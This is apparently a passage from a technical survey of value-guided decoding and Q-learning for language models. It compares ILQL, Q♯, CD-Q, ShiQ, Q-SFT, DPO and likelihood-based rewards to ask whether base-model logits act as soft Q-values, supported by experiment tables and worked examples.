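As α grows, g has to approach f, so the softmax of the Q-values turns into an ordinary next-token distribution. A token that never occurs has f = 0, and training keeps pushing its Q-value down with a force proportional to α. At α = 1.0, the Q-values therefore contain much of what a language model knows about which tokens are plausible. At 0.0001 they contain almost none of it. The Wordle agent was free to write any five letters, whether or not they formed a word, and it probably chose letters whose values training had never corrected. (The Wordle networks also started from random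 weights instead of GPT-2's, which may have contributed.)

Removing the base logits thus did no harm where the values already included a substitute for them. That substitute measures how common each token is, and the base logits measure the same thing if they act as a prior.

With ILQL, adding the base logits made the choice of α much less delicate. Snell and colleagues' results for a related method, per-token CQL, are less encouraging. Its training target uses the highest Q-value in the whole vocabulary, including tokens absent from the data. With the yes/no penalty, its best scores were:

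| α | With base logits | Values alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10.08 | −10.74 |
| 1.0 | −7.45 | −7.32 |
| 10 | −11.76 | −11.81 |

The fine-tuned base model scored −10.85 without the learned values. At α = 10, the base logits made almost no difference, as one would expect if the Q-values had come to duplicate them. At α = 0.1, they helped only slightly, perhaps because overestimates for unseen tokens had already spread through the training targets. The base logits can keep a sampler away from tokens with bad values, but they can't correct values that are wrong for ordinary tokens.

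### Tokens that the base model almost rules out

Even with the base logits included, strong guidance can favour a very unlikely token whose value is far too high. In the complaint example, one such nonsense token was seven times as probable as "sorry" at λ = 100. Snell and colleagues describe three remedies.

Top-p filtering keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, and removes the rest before steering. With p = 0.95, it keeps "unable", "sorry" and "checking" and removes the nonsense token, no matter how strong the guidance is. A stricter setting of 0.8 would also remove "checking", even though it is a good continuation.

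Lowering the base model's sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens even less likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so at λ = 100 the nonsense token would be about 400 times less probable than "sorry". This protection stops working at around λ = 160. Another drawback is that the lower temperature increases the base model's preference for "unable" over "sorry" from 2:1 to 4:1.

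The conservatism term corrects the erroneous value itself during training. Snell and colleagues found that both kinds of remedy often worked, but they preferred the conservatism term because it left less to tune when generating text.

Zhou and colleagues filter the candidate tokens by their probability under the base model. In preliminary experiments, Q♯ did about as well when it scored only the base model's 20 most probable tokens as when it scored the entire vocabulary. The base logits therefore both select the candidates and set the probabilities that the values adjust.

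### Guidance strong enough to outweigh the base model

Zhou and colleagues also varied the guidance strength λ on GSM8K validation problems. With Q^ref, divergence rose steeply as λ increased, and accuracy eventually fell below that of the unsteered model. Q♯ was much more stable.

With exact values, Q^ref could not have done worse than the base model. Each steered choice would raise the average Q^ref at that point or leave it unchanged, and the gains would add up over the text. The fall in accuracy must therefore come mainly from errors in the learned values. Suppose two tokens both lead to a right answer 80% of the time, but the network estimates 85% for one of them. Q^ref multiplies that token's odds by 1.6 at λ = 10 and by 148 at λ = 100. For rewards of 0 or 1, Q♯ multiplies the odds by about 1.06 at either strength, because its adjustment approaches the ratio of the two success probabilities.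 The base model's probabilities for the two tokens therefore still affect the choice under Q♯, even at strengths where Q^ref overrides them.

Snell and colleagues' Reddit trials show a more extreme collapse. The next table gives scores for the votes reward, with values trained on real votes. Entropy measures how varied whole comments are, and zero means the model always makes the same choices.

| λ | ILQL score | ILQL entropy | Single-step score | Single-step entropy |
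|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.87 | 128 | 4.87 | 128 |
| 1 | 6.29 | 39 | 6.23 | 34 |
| 8 | 9.05 | 1.6 | 0.09 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 9.83 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.0 |

At λ = 1, the two sets of values were equally useful. By λ = 8, the base model had little influence on either agent, and the result depended on which few comments had the highest values. ILQL's top-ranked comments scored well on the classifier that predicted votes, while the single-step agent's scored close to zero.

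Much weaker guidance can remove most of the toxicity. In a small study with 41 people, raters called 27% of the unsteered model's comments toxic, compared with 2.4% for ILQL at λ = 4 and none at λ = 32. In 282 of 289 comparisons between sets of five comments, they judged the λ = 4 set more diverse.

### Moving the values to another model

Mudgal and colleagues tested in 2023 and 2024 whether a value function has to be retrained when the base model changes. They applied CD-Q values trained for PaLM 2-XXS to two other models in the same family, PaLM 2-S for reply length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, steering with the values worked about as well as best-of-K on the new model. In the original trials, only blockwise selection had matched best-of-K, and only for length, so the transfer tests probably used blocks too.

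Best-of-K is a strong baseline, but Mudgal and colleagues didn't train a value function for either new model, so their tests can't show how much the transfer reduced accuracy.

They also applied the values to a version of PaLM 2-XXS that DPO had already trained on the same helpfulness and harmlessness reward. Selecting from eight blocks at a time with this model gave about the same win rate and total divergence as selecting from 32 with the original model. The bound on the divergence from selection is 1.2 per block for K = 8 and 2.5 for K = 32, or 2.4 and 5.0 for a reply of two blocks. The DPO model had already moved about 2.5 from the original, so eight samples were enough to bring the total to about 5. Divergence from selection grows only with the logarithm of K, so each further unit takes more samples to add than the last, whereas the divergence from DPO training takes no extra samples.

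In this case the base logits do include values for a chosen reward, as the soft-Q reading says, because DPO training added them. For complete replies, training at temperature η₁ and then steering at η₂ multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/η₁ + r/η₂), so the combination is stronger guidance towards one reward. Mudgal and colleagues add the two divergences, but this is only approximate because they measured the DPO model's share of the divergence on its own replies instead of the selected ones.

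### Small value networks and large base models

A small network can also steer a much larger model without any transfer, if it learns from the larger model's text. Zhou and colleagues steered 70-billion-parameter Llama models on the 500 MATH test problems with value networks of one and three billion parameters:

| Base model | Value network | One answer | Vote of eight | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
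| Llama 3 70B | None | 45.6% | 55.6% | 0 |
| | 1B | 46.4% | 55.5% | 3.12 |
| | 3B | 46.7% | 55.3% | 5.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 60.6% | 69.0% | 0 |
| | 1B | 63.1% | 72.5% | 4.98 |
| | 3B | 64.1% | 72.7% | 4.99 |

The training procedure collects its first round of solutions from the model it will steer, and the paper describes no exception for the 70B models. The value networks therefore presumably learned from 70B solutions, and the experiment tests whether a small network can evaluate a large model's solutions. It seems to be able to for Llama 3.1, although each score has a standard error of about two points. The changes for Llama 3 are too small to interpret.

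A small network adds relatively little computation to a large base model. By Han and colleagues' formula, scoring 20 candidates per token with a 1B network increases the computation of a 70B model by about 29%, but that of an 8B model by 250%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues' value-guided search is closer to a transfer test, because its value network was trained on completions from a 1.5B model. The search's lead over majority voting was about as large with a 7B model as with the 1.5B model, but it mostly disappeared with a 14B model, which also had the smallest search budget.

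*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, from February 2026, likewise reports good results when a small value model steers a much larger one. The best results often came from steering an even smaller share of tokens than when the two models were closer in size. This would make sense if a mismatched value function is reliable about large differences between tokens but not small ones.

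*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) changes the base model during a single reply, choosing among several specialised models for each token according to each model's estimated long-term reward for the task. The paper reports up to 1.56 times the average reward of the best earlier decoding method. This result shows how much the choice of base model can matter under a fixed reward, but the paper doesn't test whether values learned for one model suit another.

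### Why transfer can work when the theory ties values to one model

Exact token values are specific to one base model because they average over its continuations. Values that are inexact for a new base model can still steer it successfully. If the values of all candidate tokens at some position are too high by the same amount, the softmax cancels the error. If the differences between them are all too large by the same factor, the effect is the same as stronger guidance.

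Suppose a better model answers the customer's complaint, with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.65 for "unable", "sorry" and "checking" in place of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The differences between the new values are exactly half those between the old ones, so steering with the old values at λ = 2 gives the same probabilities as steering with the correct ones at λ = 4. A researcher who varies λ and plots reward against divergence would see no loss from using the old values. Blockwise selection can tolerate even larger changes in the values, because it uses only their order.

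Transfer fails when the new model changes that order. In the two-branch example, a new model might find the winning path on the right 50% of the time instead of 5%. The old Q^ref for the right branch is still 0.05, below the 0.1 for the left, although the correct value is now 0.5. At λ = 10, steering with the old value at the first choice gives an expected reward of 0.44, compared with 0.98 for the correct value. The KL-optimal value of the right branch changes much less, from 0.70 to 0.93, and with either value the model goes right more than 99% of the time. Q* already accounts for later steering, so with strong guidance it can depend less than Q^ref on the base model's skill.

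The simplest explanation for the successful transfers is that the models were similar. Mudgal and colleagues stayed within the PaLM 2 family, and their DPO model was a modified copy of the original. But a modest divergence doesn't guarantee similar values. At a divergence of 2.5, the average of a reward between 0 and 1 could in principle differ by as much as 0.92, with one model almost always succeeding and the other succeeding about 8% of the time. The same continuations have to lead to reward under both models, which overall similarity makes likely but doesn't ensure. If similarity is why transfer works, the values still depend on the base model, as the theory requires. The experiments just didn't change that model enough to show the dependence, so they would favour neither reading of the logits.

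Another possibility is that the learned values are too coarse to depend much on one model. The CD-Q network agreed with human annotators on only 63% of reply pairs. It may have learned mostly to recognise rudeness or helpfulness in the text already written, and those features count for or against a reply no matter which model finishes it. Liu and colleagues warn that values trained on one model's text become inaccurate on unfamiliar text, but a coarse feature may still be accurate there. Values for mathematics should transfer less well, because the chance of finishing a proof depends on the skill of the model finishing it. The weak result with the 14B model fits this prediction.

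If the added values were coarse, the system would be nearly modular. The base model would produce fluent and competent continuations, and the added values would set a preference among them. The reading of the base model as a prior describes this division directly. On the soft-Q reading, the same added values would have to combine well with the implicit rewards of several base models. Haarnoja and colleagues' results on robot arms suggest that they could, as long as those rewards don't conflict strongly with the chosen reward.

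Blockwise selection probably accounts for part of the success as well. The new model writes all K candidates, so an error in the values can at worst select the least suitable of K ordinary continuations. This procedure adds nothing to the logits, so a successful transfer by blocks would look the same whether the logits were values or only log-probabilities. Testing the additive rule would require training values separately for two base models, then swapping them and adding them to the logits at every token.

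## Tests that use the model's own logits as values

When a separate network supplies the values, steering gives the same results whether one interprets the base logits as soft Q-values or only as probabilities. Some researchers have instead used the model's own logits as values, by training them as Q-values or by reading a reward from them. These experiments can test the soft-Q interpretation if one compares each result with what the same logits would produce if treated only as probabilities.

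### Training the logits with a Bellman loss

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, fine-tuned language models by Q-learning without a separate value network. They began with the recursion for the KL-optimal value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + η log [sum over b of π_ref(b | sa) exp(Q(sa, b)/η)]

The naive method uses the network's logits as Q and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, called a Bellman loss. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(Q/η), so the sampler has to run the base model as well as the trained one. The untrained policy also differs from the base model. The network begins as a copy of the base model, so the formula includes the base logits twice, once as a prior and once as values. In the complaint example at η = 0.5, this would cube the base probabilities, and the untrained policy would write "unable" 89% of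 the time instead of 60%.

Clavier and colleagues' first correction stores the whole sum, log π_ref + Q/η, in the logits ℓ. An ordinary softmax of ℓ is then the optimal policy, and the equation becomes

η ℓ(s, a) = r(s, a) + η log π_ref(a | s) + η v(sa)

where v is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator in a given context. Training now starts from the base policy, but not from a good set of values. If every reward were zero, the base model would already be optimal and training should leave it alone. Yet putting the base logits into the equation leaves an error of η[v_ref(sa) − v_ref(s)] at each token before the last. If v_ref is 12 in one context and 15 in the next, the error at η = 0.1 is 0.3, which is large compared with a reward between 0 and 1. The first updates would go towards removing such errors, and Clavier and colleagues expect them to push the policy away from the base model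 as a side effect.

The second correction uses reward shaping to subtract the base model's log-denominators:

η [ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a)] = r(s, a) + η [v(sa) − v_ref(sa)]

Both sides are now zero when the reward is zero and the network is unchanged.

The second correction removes an error that would have been zero if the raw base logits were consistent Q-values for the reward log π_ref, given at each token. They aren't, because next-token training never fixes their log-denominators. The base model's log-probabilities are consistent, because their log-denominator is always zero. The second correction is algebraically the same as starting the earlier version from these log-probabilities instead of the raw logits. So although the method treats logits as Q-values, it gets its good starting point by discarding the log-denominators, the only information in the raw logits beyond the probabilities.

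The third correction speeds up learning. When the reward comes only at the end, a one-step loss moves it back by about one token per update, so a 300-token reply would need about 300 updates before the first token received any signal. Adding up the equation from position t to the end gives a loss that uses the final reward R at every position:

[R − η log(π(rest of text) / π_ref(rest of text)) − η(v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t))]²

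The equation holds along every possible text, not just on average, so the training texts can come from any source without reweighting.

After successful training, the logits contain more than probabilities, because the quantity η(v − v_ref) equals V*, the best achievable score from the current context. For "I am" in the complaint example at η = 0.5, V* is 0.64, so training would raise the log-denominator by 1.29, although this shift alone has no effect on sampling. Before training, the same quantity is zero in every context. The values come from the reward that Clavier and colleagues supplied.

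ShiQ was tested against contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) by training a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on scored replies. CoPG treats each complete reply as one choice and uses only probability ratios, so it shows how well the same logits work as probabilities. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the two methods reached similar rewards at similar divergence, although only CoPG needs pairs of replies. Leaving out the second correction made ShiQ worse, and leaving out the third kept the reward from reaching earlier tokens. But a version that applied the loss only at the start of each reply did as well as the full method, so values at later tokens added no measurable benefit.

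ShiQ did better than CoPG and DPO on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use where individual turns earn rewards, probably because its loss used the position of each reward, while the other two used only the total. The test set had only 40 examples. ShiQ also did better in a small grid world, where all the methods found a single reward at the goal, but only ShiQ consistently picked up an additional reward along the way.

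*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also trains logits to approximate Q-values in a path-finding task that rewards reaching the target and penalises steps between unconnected nodes. This shows that a language model's output layer can learn to represent Q-values, but not that it already did so after next-token training.

### Storing Q-values in probabilities

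In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) used token probabilities instead of logits as values. They argued that ordinary Q-learning wastes knowledge from pretraining, because it discards the model's probabilities and trains a new output layer from random weights. Their method keeps the existing output layer and changes the training loss. If the observed token has an estimated value w between 0 and 1, the loss gives that token a weight of w and spreads the remaining 1 − w over the rest of the vocabulary.

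Suppose that "unable", "sorry" and "checking" make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data and have values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Training then moves their probabilities to about 0.12, 0.24 and 0.05, each the product of frequency and value. The other 0.59 is spread thinly over the vocabulary. Dividing each probability by the token's frequency recovers the value, and the method does this when it computes the target for the previous token:

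target(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × max over b of [p(b | sa) / π_data(b | sa)]

Here p is the network in training, π_data is the distribution of tokens in the dataset, and γ discounts later rewards. The value is thus a ratio of two models' probabilities. Taken literally, the formula can give rare tokens values that are too high. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the weight spread evenly across the vocabulary alone gives each token a probability of about 0.000012. For a token that appears once per million tokens of data, the ratio would be about 12, but no value can exceed 1.

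When generating text, Q-SFT adds λp to the logits of another copy of the model, fine-tuned on the dataset in the usual way. Because it adds p rather than the ratio, the bonus still depends partly on frequency. In the example, "checking" gets a smaller bonus than "unable" despite its higher value. Clavier and colleagues criticise the method because it is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy, even in the ideal case, and because it needs two networks at generation time.

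The language experiments used GPT-2 Medium, and the household tasks in ALFWorld used LLaVA-1.6, a model that also reads images. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld, average of six task types | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% |

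The chess and Wordle networks started from random weights. So did a robot-arm controller, which picked up objects in 94% of attempts, compared with 92% for an established Q-learning method. The loss therefore works even when the starting logits contain no knowledge.

Hong and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps by training successively larger GPT-2 models on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data. With the larger models, Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL, which supports the claim that Q-SFT retains more from pretraining. But the retained information is a set of probabilities. Q-SFT's target for each token is the token's frequency times its value, and a pretrained model already estimates the frequency well, so the benefit would be the same if the original logits contained no values.

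### What preference training adds to the logits

The title of Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper calls a language model "secretly a Q-function", but its main result concerns models trained with DPO on pairs of complete replies to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues start from the recursion for the optimal policy, solve it for the reward and add up the rewards along a reply. Most of the values cancel, which leaves

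r(reply) = V*(prompt) + η × sum over tokens of log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

V*(prompt) is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the comparison, and DPO can learn from preferences by adjusting only the ratio. If DPO reaches the optimum, η times the log-ratio at each token is that token's advantage. Any reward consistent with the assumed model of preferences can take this form.

The log of the ratio subtracts the base model's own logits. Before preference training, π equals π_ref, so the ratio is 1 and every token has an advantage of zero. The derivation therefore assigns no values to the base model. The only basis for calling a model a Q-function before this training is the formal identity, which holds for any logits.

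Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level values in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary of this post to mention an offer of $250,000 and a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the false words, although the training data had compared only whole summaries.

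This suggests that DPO can identify which tokens made a summary bad, but preference training could also have produced this result by merely sharpening the base distribution. In that case, the log-ratio would be proportional to the base log-probability, apart from a constant in each context. It would then penalise any word that is unlikely under the base model, such as "250" after a post about $38,000. Ruling this out would require comparing the ratios with the base model's log-probabilities on errors to which that model gives high probability.

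Rafailov and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. For a fully trained model, the log-probability of a partial text equals its reward so far, plus the base model's log-probability and the value of what remains, up to scale and a constant. Searching for probable text therefore amounts to searching for high reward with a penalty for diverging from the base model. GPT-4 judged the summaries on 256 prompts, and using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10% to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often. Beam search can also improve models with no preference training, and the experiment did not include the original model as a control, so it does not show that the gain came from learned values.

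The log-ratio between a preference-trained model and the same model before that training can also steer a different base model. Proxy tuning computes this ratio for each token and adds it to the other model's logits. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is the steering rule with an advantage as the added value. The values come from a difference between two models' logits, while the logits of the model being steered still act as a prior.

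### Using likelihood as a reward

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does take its reward from a single model. It argues that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. Li, Xu and colleagues compute the reward from the logits with the inverse of the soft Bellman equation, as Chen and colleagues do. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. Ordinary training text also contains bad arguments and unhelpful replies, and a model that predicts it well must also give those probability.

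This reward ranks complete replies by their log-probability, so it could replace a learned value function only if more probable text were also better by the chosen standard, which is not the case in the complaint example.

Training on likelihood also depends on weakening or removing the entropy bonus of the soft-Q reading, because with the full bonus the model would already be optimal. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that without the bonus, the best choice in every context is the most probable token. Training on this reward therefore pushes a model towards stock phrases and repetitive text, a tendency called triviality bias.

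Their correction uses two versions of one model, π_b before and π_s after fine-tuning on good examples. The reward for a token is

log π_s + k (1 − π_s)^m log(π_s / π_b)

where k and m are positive constants. The added term rewards tokens that fine-tuning made more probable, and its weight falls to zero for tokens that are already almost certain. This is again a ratio of tuned to base probabilities, although the tuning here was imitation of good examples and not preference training.

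Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write and Qwen2.5-7B-Math to solve problems. In the table, each row adds a stage to the fine-tuned model. Other language models judged the writing:

| Training | Long texts | Writing in six fields, average | Mathematics, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 57.7 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.1 | 68.0 | 44.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then likelihood reward | 84.5 | 70.0 | 48.9 |
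| Fine-tuning, then corrected reward | 86.3 | 71.5 | 50.2 |

Likelihood was a useful reward despite its bias, and in mathematics it gave a larger gain than the correction did. This gain could occur even if the logits are only log-probabilities and contain no values for correct reasoning. A model's most common answer is often more accurate than a single sample, which is why voting works so well on mathematics problems, and pushing a model towards its more probable answers can exploit this. The reward also relied partly on data from outside the model, since fine-tuning had used high-quality examples and the method compares each group of sampled replies with a reference reply from the dataset.

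### One network with two kinds of reward

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model. An implicit reward model uses token probabilities to score a reply by η log(π/π_ref), as in DPO. An explicit one has a separate output that applies a single set of weights to the network's hidden state, its internal vector at the end of the reply. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss, so a difference in accuracy must come from how they compute the reward.

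Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise good replies without learning to write them. This contradicts one proposed explanation for implicit models' weaker results, which is that they have to learn both. To score every correct reply above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, a model needs to raise the total probability of correct replies by a factor of at most exp(δ/η). If that factor is 2.7 and the original probability was one in a billion, the model will still almost never write a correct reply.

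One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every node once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model trained from a Pythia model with a billion parameters told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. However, the implicit model generated no correct routes. The ratio can therefore contain accurate values that don't show up in the model's samples. These values come from training, since the ratio starts at 1 for every reply.

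Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit models to their dependence on particular tokens. Training an implicit model to prefer "I am sorry" raises the probabilities of those tokens, but the score of "My apologies" may stay the same or even fall. An explicit model produces similar hidden states for the two phrases, so raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other.

The explicit and implicit models were both trained on a general set of preference pairs, starting from six language models with between one and eight billion parameters. The explicit models were more accurate on new replies like those in training, and also when the replies were paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit models did about as well or better. The results on paraphrases and translations matter for steering because a steered model often produces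 wording that was not in its value function's training data. The models ranked complete replies in these tests, so the results give only indirect evidence about values for unfinished ones.

### Values in the hidden states

If an output trained on hidden states can predict reward well, the network may already compute information that its logits don't reflect. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the internal representations of general language models are good at telling correct reasoning from incorrect. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for where in the network such information is located.

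Xu and colleagues trained a small network, or probe, to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer would be correct. The probe's target is the base-policy value of the context, which is the chance that the model will succeed if it continues unsteered. They then removed hidden-state coordinates from the probe's input, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The probe kept its accuracy with less than 1% of the coordinates, and they call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

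The predictions were informative but not strong. Each test compared the scores of two questions before the model had written anything, one that it would answer correctly and one that it would get wrong. The first scored higher in 67% of pairs, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. The model's next-token log-probability gave 48%, and question length alone gave 62%. For the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than the value neurons on both benchmarks.

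The failure of the next-token probability is expected, given how the softmax works. The chance of answering a question correctly is a property of the whole context. Adding it to the logit of every candidate token would leave the probabilities unchanged, so next-token training does not push the model to encode it in the logits. The hidden state can still contain it, for instance because a question's difficulty helps predict how the text will continue.

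Another experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. A model wrote four candidates for each paragraph of a solution, and a scoring rule chose which one to keep. The hidden-state probe in this test predicted how much a paragraph had changed the chance of a correct answer. The scores are percentages of problems solved on a 500-problem mathematics benchmark, MATH500, averaged over three models:

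| Rule for choosing the paragraph | Solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.1% |
| Log-ratio of the tuned model to its base model | 63.5% |
| Average token log-probability | 64.2% |
| Lowest token log-probability | 66.2% |
| Model's own estimate that the candidate is correct | 67.3% |
| Probe on hidden states | 72.3% |

Neither log-probabilities nor log-ratios ranked paragraphs clearly better than chance. The log-ratio result is more surprising, because log-ratios should equal advantages if reinforcement learning has reached its optimum. Either training did not reach that optimum, or the ratios were too noisy for ranking.

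The comparison favours the probe in some ways. Xu and colleagues trained it on problems from the same benchmark, using success rates estimated by completing solutions many times, and used the layer where it worked best, whereas the log-probability scores had no such training. The results also look noisy, since with one model a majority vote solved only 64.8% of the problems and random choice solved 77.3%. Still, if the logits were usable values for correct reasoning, choosing by them should have beaten choosing at random.

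Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the value neurons. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, they zeroed value neurons making up 1% of the coordinates in one layer. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. It was 74.6% when they zeroed random coordinates instead, and 76.4% when they zeroed the coordinates most useful to a next-token probe. They tested recall of facts in one of the four layers, and it barely changed.

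These coordinates clearly matter for reasoning, but possibly not because they represent value. Xu and colleagues warn that the chosen neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and removing those could damage the model whatever they represent. Written reasoning also takes many more tokens than recalling a fact, so the same damage has more chances to cause an error. Most of the models had already been trained on instructions or rewards, so it is unclear how much of this information comes from next-token prediction.

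A separate value function can use such information without any assumptions about the logits. For example, Einbinder and colleagues' safety filter does this by taking the base model's internal state as input.
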